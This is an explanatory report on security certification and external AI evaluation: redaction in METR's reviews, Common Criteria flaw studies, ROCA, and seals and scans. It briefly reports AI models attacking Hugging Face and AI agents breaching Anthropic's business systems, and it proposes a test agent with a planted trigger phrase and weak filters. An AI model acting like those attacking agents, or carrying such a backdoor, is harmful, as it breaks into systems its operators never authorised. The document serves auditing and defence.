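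| What assessors can reveal about the limits | The access they received, and whether they think a redaction was justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limitations of its work |

Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument resembles the one for giving chip evaluators the source code.

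OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it received this access, and its work in autumn 2026 shows how much redaction can matter. In October, METR published a review of part of the company's August risk report. It did this work under older terms that gave it less access and let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather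 than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

METR had also read passages that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. 春夏冬 reports that these included examples of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring responded. After reading them, METR judged two of the risks to be higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested, and recommended that Anthropic release four of the redacted items.

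The next month, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October.

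METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redaction rights evidently did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

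METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a similar statement for several companies at once. It said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

These statements tell readers when evidence is missing, but readers still cannot weigh it themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, especially in a field with no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. For example, METR said in its November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

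Repeating the tests would help, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that this may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

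Assessors also need to be independent enough to object to a redaction. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture is also a large customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An assessor that depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to say publicly that the company removed something important.

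Common Criteria laboratories could adopt METR's practice without publishing their technical reports. With each certificate, the certification body could disclose whether the evaluators had the source code or model weights, how many attacks they tried, and whether the vendor had anything removed from the public documents. It could also state whether the product would still pass if its design leaked. Suppose the best attack on the photo checker scores 20 points, including 7 for sensitive knowledge of the product. The checker would pass at EAL4, which requires 14 points. If the design became public, the score would fall to 13 and the checker would fail. Attackers could take the statement as a hint that such an attack exists, but the retailer would learn from it that the certificate depends on the vendor keeping the design secret.

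## Do certificates go with better security, and how long do they hold?

Stricter Common Criteria evaluations are modestly correlated with less severe flaws in ordinary IT products. Some website seals and payment-card scans have a much worse record. There seem to be no outcome studies of AI-specific certificates yet. Any certificate loses value as attackers learn new methods and as the vendor changes the product, and AI products can change every few weeks.

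### Flaws in products with Common Criteria certificates

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active, with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, describe a program that matches the two as follows:

1. It takes the vendor, product name and version from the official list of certified products.
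2. It searches the database for products from the same vendor with the same version number.
3. It compares the product names and accepts a match if they are similar enough.
4. It assigns the certified product every vulnerability that the database lists for the matching product.

Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and judged 89% of them correct. The program found a match for only 684 certificates, or 13%, partly because the database has no entry for many products. In total, 362 certified products had at least one listed vulnerability, and together they had 3,114. The researchers left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

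They then tested whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while the certificate was valid. They used rank correlation, where 0 means no link and −1 means that stricter requirements always go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| What the evaluators examined | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
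|---|---|---|
| How the vendor tracks versions of its files | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| How much material that tracking covers | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| The evaluators' own tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall evaluation assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
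| The vendor's procedure for handling reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher assurance level had about as many vulnerabilities as the others, but they tended to be less severe. The correlation between level and severity was −0.35. Janovsky and colleagues call this strong, but it looks more modest given that it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank.

Evaluation may not have caused even this link between higher levels and milder flaws. Tracking file versions was as closely associated with milder flaws as searching for vulnerabilities was, so the levels may partly reflect how well a vendor runs its engineering. The study also mixed many types of product. Firewalls, for example, face the internet and can have very severe flaws. If they usually received lower levels than other products, the same pattern would appear even if evaluation changed nothing.

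The last row of the table shows that vendors with stricter procedures for handling reports had slightly more vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for the opposite pattern, so this result needs confirming. A plausible explanation is that companies that invite reports receive and publish more of them. Counting published flaws can therefore make a responsible vendor look worse than one that ignores reports.

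### Why "6 in 10" is not a failure rate

Of the matched vulnerabilities in products other than smartcards, 41% became public before the product's certification date and 59% afterwards. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at the same university, cited the second figure as "roughly 6 in 10" in an interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), to explain that a certification document describes a product at one point in the past.

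The figure doesn't measure what share of flaws evaluators miss. Suppose a product's flaws come to light at a steady rate from two years before certification until three years after it. Then 60% of them will become public after certification even if the evaluation had no effect. If the evaluators did remove many flaws, there would be fewer in total, but the share that became public after certification could stay the same or rise.

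To learn whether certification works, researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Janovsky and colleagues compared the types of flaw in certified products with those an earlier study had found in open-source software, and they were much the same. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for its data, were the most common. The comparison does not show which group had more flaws per product.

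The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation excluded. One network camera, for example, was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect any device to its local network. A flaw exploited over that network would still count against the camera in the study, although the evaluators probably never tested for it. This way of counting is sensible for buyers, who would want to know about the flaw, but it is unfair to evaluators.

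The 41% may be the more worrying figure because it covers flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Some certified versions probably included a fix, but readers often can't tell from the public documents.

### ROCA, a flaw that certification missed

In January 2017, researchers found a flaw in a software library on security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips were in identity cards, laptops and login tokens. Devices with the flaw had held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ since at least 2012, according to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017).

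The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N*, is public, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut that produced primes of the form

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

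where *M* is the product of many small primes, the same for every key of a given length. Only *k* and *a* varied. A prime of 1,024 bits made this way has only about 300 bits that an attacker cannot predict.

The pattern made affected keys easy for anyone to recognise from the public key, because if *p* and *q* each leave a power of 65537 as the remainder after division by *M*, so does *N*. To break a key, the attacker guesses part of *a*, then uses Don Coppersmith's method to recover a whole prime once about half its bits are known. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100.

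Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the function, and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. The researchers found the weakness by generating a large number of keys on smartcards and studying the keys' statistics, without taking a chip apart or seeing the code. An evaluation laboratory could have done the same, but it would have needed a reason to look for a pattern that nobody had described.

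ROCA is therefore good evidence that a rigorous evaluation can miss a serious flaw for years, but one famous case cannot show how often this happens.

### Who had to be told

About 800,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw, as did at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Infineon had known about the flaw since 1 February 2017, but the vendors and the international warning system failed to alert Estonia properly. Estonia got the information it needed from researchers. In November, the government blocked the certificates on 760,000 cards, which people used for services such as health care and taxes (ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017)). Cardholders could restore their certificates with an online update, an option that other countries lacked.

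Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed why the warning was hard to interpret. A June 2017 memo to all EU members named two affected products from a company that built on Infineon's chips, but Estonia's card contained a different certified chip that used the same software library. To connect them, a reader had to trace the two products to their chips, notice the shared library, and search for every other certificate that mentioned it. The researchers' tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though a reference alone does not prove that a product is vulnerable.

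The retailer could face the same problem if researchers found a backdoor in a model with downloadable weights. The retailer's photo checker might contain a further-trained version of that model under another name, and a certificate for the checker would help only if it identified the original. A public register linking each certified AI product to the exact models inside it would let the retailer find out within minutes whether its checker was affected.

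### A seal that went with worse behaviour

Website seals are the clearest example of a certificate associated with worse security. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% failed, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 sites without it.

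Edelman explains this as adverse selection, which here means that the least trustworthy companies are the keenest to apply. An honest, well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dishonest one may gain a lot. If the certifier checks applicants only lightly, the dishonest ones get in. The effect on a visitor's judgement follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the seal = odds before × P(seal | trustworthy) / P(seal | untrustworthy).

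The seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 overall, but about 17 to 1 for sites with the seal. Edelman found that none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 with it in January 2006 were.

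TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. It also fairly objected to the measure, because its rules covered privacy, not spyware or the number of emails a site sent. Edelman replied in effect that ordinary users treat a seal as a sign of general good behaviour. He sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which supplied the test data.

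A stricter privacy seal, from BBBOnLine, did better. Of its 287 sites, 3 failed, compared with about 7 expected at the failure rate among other sites. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be luck. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

In both cases, sites paid for the seals they displayed, as AI vendors now pay for AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Edelman's result suggests a way to test whether those certificates also attract the worst vendors, by comparing how often secure and insecure products hold them. The result alone doesn't show that they do.

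### Payment-card scans, tested with a decoy shop

Shops that accept payment cards online must follow a security standard set by the card companies. Most small shops show that they comply with a questionnaire and a remote scan of their website. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans, repaired only what each scanner required for a pass, and counted the flaws that remained.

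| Scanner | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6, not officially approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, not officially approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners passed an online shop that still sent sensitive information without encryption. None detected that an attacker could type database commands into the login form, one of the best-known flaws in web software. Some reported a serious problem and passed the shop anyway. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the most expensive service used the same system as one that cost a sixth as much.

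The researchers then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This suggests that the requirement was poorly enforced, but it can't show whether certified shops were safer than others because the figure covers online shops in general.

Shops had little reason to choose a strict scanner. In 2007, the founder of a scanning company complained that "the entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities" (Vaas, 2007, *Security Experts*). He had a commercial interest in criticising competitors, but the results from the decoy shop later supported his complaint. A vendor choosing between AI certifiers has the same incentive to prefer an easy test.

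### Statistics from a scheme's owner

HITRUST's certification for AI builds on its general security assessment. The company's 2025 *Trust Report* states that 99.41% of certified environments had no breach in 2024. HITRUST sells the certification, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but few other schemes publish breach figures.

The remaining 0.59% is hard to interpret without a comparison. HITRUST learns of breaches mainly from customers' reports, and some customers may not notice a breach or may decide that it is outside the certified environment. Companies that can afford a demanding certification may also have had larger security teams to begin with. A fairer test would compare certified companies with companies of similar size and budget that did not apply, and would use breach records from a source other than HITRUST.

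### Delve and the disputed SOC 2 reports

DeepDelver (2026) says in *Delve* that the compliance start-up Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The American Bazaar reports that Delve's anonymous accuser claimed to have worked at one of its former clients.

Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. It also says that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Captain Compliance sells compliance products, and its account is less reliable than a court finding or a regulator's report.

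Delve replied that independent, accredited firms carry out the audits and customers can choose their own auditor. It said it supplies templates, as its competitors do, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'", according to AIChief.

The dispute is about what auditors did after the drafts were written. A standard paragraph about how a company removes former employees' access would be harmless if an auditor then checked the accounts and corrected the text, but fraudulent if the auditor signed it without checking. The finished reports could look identical, so a retailer could not tell from reading one whether the auditor had checked. The retailer could ask the auditor to confirm the work, or ask the vendor for the list of accounts the auditor sampled.

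### No results yet for AI certificates

No published study seems to have tested whether products with AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar certificates suffer fewer successful attacks. The certificates are new, and relatively few products have them. If 2% of uncertified agents had a reportable incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

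They would also need a record of incidents. The Masaryk method relies on the US vulnerability database, which is better suited to recording a flaw in a numbered software release than an email that deceives one retailer's agent. The sec-certs entry for *Huawei MindSpore 1.2* lists no vulnerabilities, but the program also found no matching product in the database, so we can infer little about MindSpore's security from the empty list.

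Researchers could get results sooner by adapting the decoy shop test. They could build a refund agent with known weaknesses, such as a hidden trigger phrase, a tool with too much access and a filter that ignores encoded text. They could then submit it to several certifiers and record which weaknesses each one finds and which it requires the vendor to fix. This would show whether certifiers can tell a weak agent from a stronger one, though not how often real customers lose money. Certifiers might forbid such tests in their contracts. Some of the payment-card scanning companies banned customers from publishing comparisons, so Rahaman and colleagues withheld the scanners' names.

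### Was the part that failed ever audited?

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

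Anthropic advertises a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Whether the intrusion is evidence against the report and certificates depends on their scope. A SOC 2 report on an AI service usually describes the systems that deliver the service, and may leave out payroll, internal chat and the outside companies that run them. If the attackers entered through an excluded system, the auditors' opinion could still be correct. If they entered through a system that was in scope, either a control failed after the audit or the controls worked as described but were too weak.

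The public accounts do not show which of these happened. The retailer's contact details might be among those exposed, and a system excluded from the audit can hold its data just as easily as an audited one. The retailer could ask its vendor for a list of every system that stores its information and compare it with the report's scope.

### How certificates age

*Do security certification schemes improve security?* (Janovsky, 2022) puts the usual life of a Common Criteria certificate at about three to six years. The certificate for MindSpore 1.2 runs from 4 April 2022 to 4 April 2027, and the sec-certs record still lists it as active, with no maintenance updates. Huawei had released version 2 of MindSpore before it received the certificate for version 1.9.

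Commercial models change much faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, Google would release about 150 models before a five-year certificate expired.

A certificate can become outdated even if the product stays the same. The chips with the ROCA flaw were as weak in 2012 as in October 2017, when attackers gained a method to use against them. The photo checker's certificate would become outdated in the same way if someone published a better attack on image classifiers. The certificate for an agent on a rented model becomes outdated both because the model changes and because attacks improve.

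Updating a product can also end its certified status. MindSpore 1.2 is certified but lacks later repairs, and no laboratory has evaluated the software with those repairs installed. Most users should install the repairs. A buyer whose contract requires the certified version may be unable to, so the contract should allow security updates.

### Evaluating again

The most thorough remedy is to evaluate the new version, reusing earlier results for parts that have not changed. Certification bodies can also have the vulnerability analysis repeated on an unchanged product to account for newer attacks. A repeat analysis would have suited the hardened models in the MindSpore evaluation, which faced a much stronger set of public attacks by 2024 than in 2020.

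Evaluation time is the main obstacle to certification. If each evaluation of the refund agent took three months and the AI developer replaced the model every two, the agent would never run on a certified model. The vendor could ask the developer to keep an old version available, but the agent would miss improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection. Full evaluation makes more sense for parts that change slowly, such as the order system that enforces the refund limit.

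*Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a talk at the September 2026 Common Criteria conference (ICCC), argued that certification's roles and processes should evolve as AI advances instead of being replaced. Reusing evidence for stable parts would be one such change.

### Maintaining the certificate

A vendor can extend a Common Criteria certificate to cover small changes without repeating the evaluation. The vendor writes a confidential impact analysis explaining why the changes are minor, and the certification body decides whether to accept it.

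Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which vulnerabilities were found after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed a vulnerability as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in the confidential analysis. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell.

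A "minor" change to a machine learning product is as hard to define here as a "significant" one is under the EU's AI Act. Retraining the photo checker doesn't change its code, but it could make the checker accept altered photographs it used to reject. A certification body would therefore have to judge a change by its effects, using attack tests on the old and new versions.

### Watching the product continuously

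Continuous monitoring replaces the occasional audit with frequent checks. AIUC's quarterly attack tests and FedRAMP's automated evidence are steps towards this. For the refund agent, a vendor could run a secret set of attack messages against every new model before customers use it, then watch real refunds for unusual patterns.

Monitoring real refunds catches large frauds better than those kept small enough to avoid an alert. Suppose the agent normally grants 400 refunds a day, give or take about 20. To avoid constant false alarms, the retailer sets the alert at 460. Fraudsters who obtained 50 undeserved refunds a day, at £50 each, would usually stay below the alert and take £2,500 daily. The retailer could find them sooner by checking a random sample of refunds by hand, or by comparing refunds with the courier's delivery records.

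Testing each new model has the opposite weakness. It can find attacks before any money is lost, but only those that resemble the ones in the test set. A monitoring scheme also needs a rule for bad results. If the success rate of attacks rises from 2% to 5% after an update, for example, someone must have the authority to restore the old model or suspend the certificate. Otherwise the vendor will keep selling the product despite frequent evidence of a problem.

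### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes before they make them. Congress confirmed this power at the end of 2022, and the FDA set out its approach for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024). The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

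- a description of the specific changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan needs the usual review. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after sale.

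The vendor of the photo checker could write a plan of this kind for monthly retraining. In it, the vendor would promise to add only photographs from verified returns, keep the same type of model, and test each new version on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 altered photographs that the training team never sees. The vendor would release a version only if it wrongly rejected at most 5% of the genuine photographs and accepted at most 10% of the altered ones. The certifier would examine the plan once, then check records and repeat some of the tests.

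Fixed limits matter in such a plan because a rule that allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last would allow the checker to become 12 points worse over twelve monthly updates. The altered photographs would also need to be replaced regularly, because a checker that resists the attacks of 2026 may fail against those of 2027. The FDA's model has no method for this, since medical devices rarely face opponents who study each update.

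The refund agent is a harder case because its vendor doesn't control the training of the rented model. The vendor can't list the changes in advance, but it can commit to tests that any new model must pass before customers use it. For that commitment to work, the AI developer has to keep the old model running until the tests are finished, and for some time afterwards in case the new one fails.
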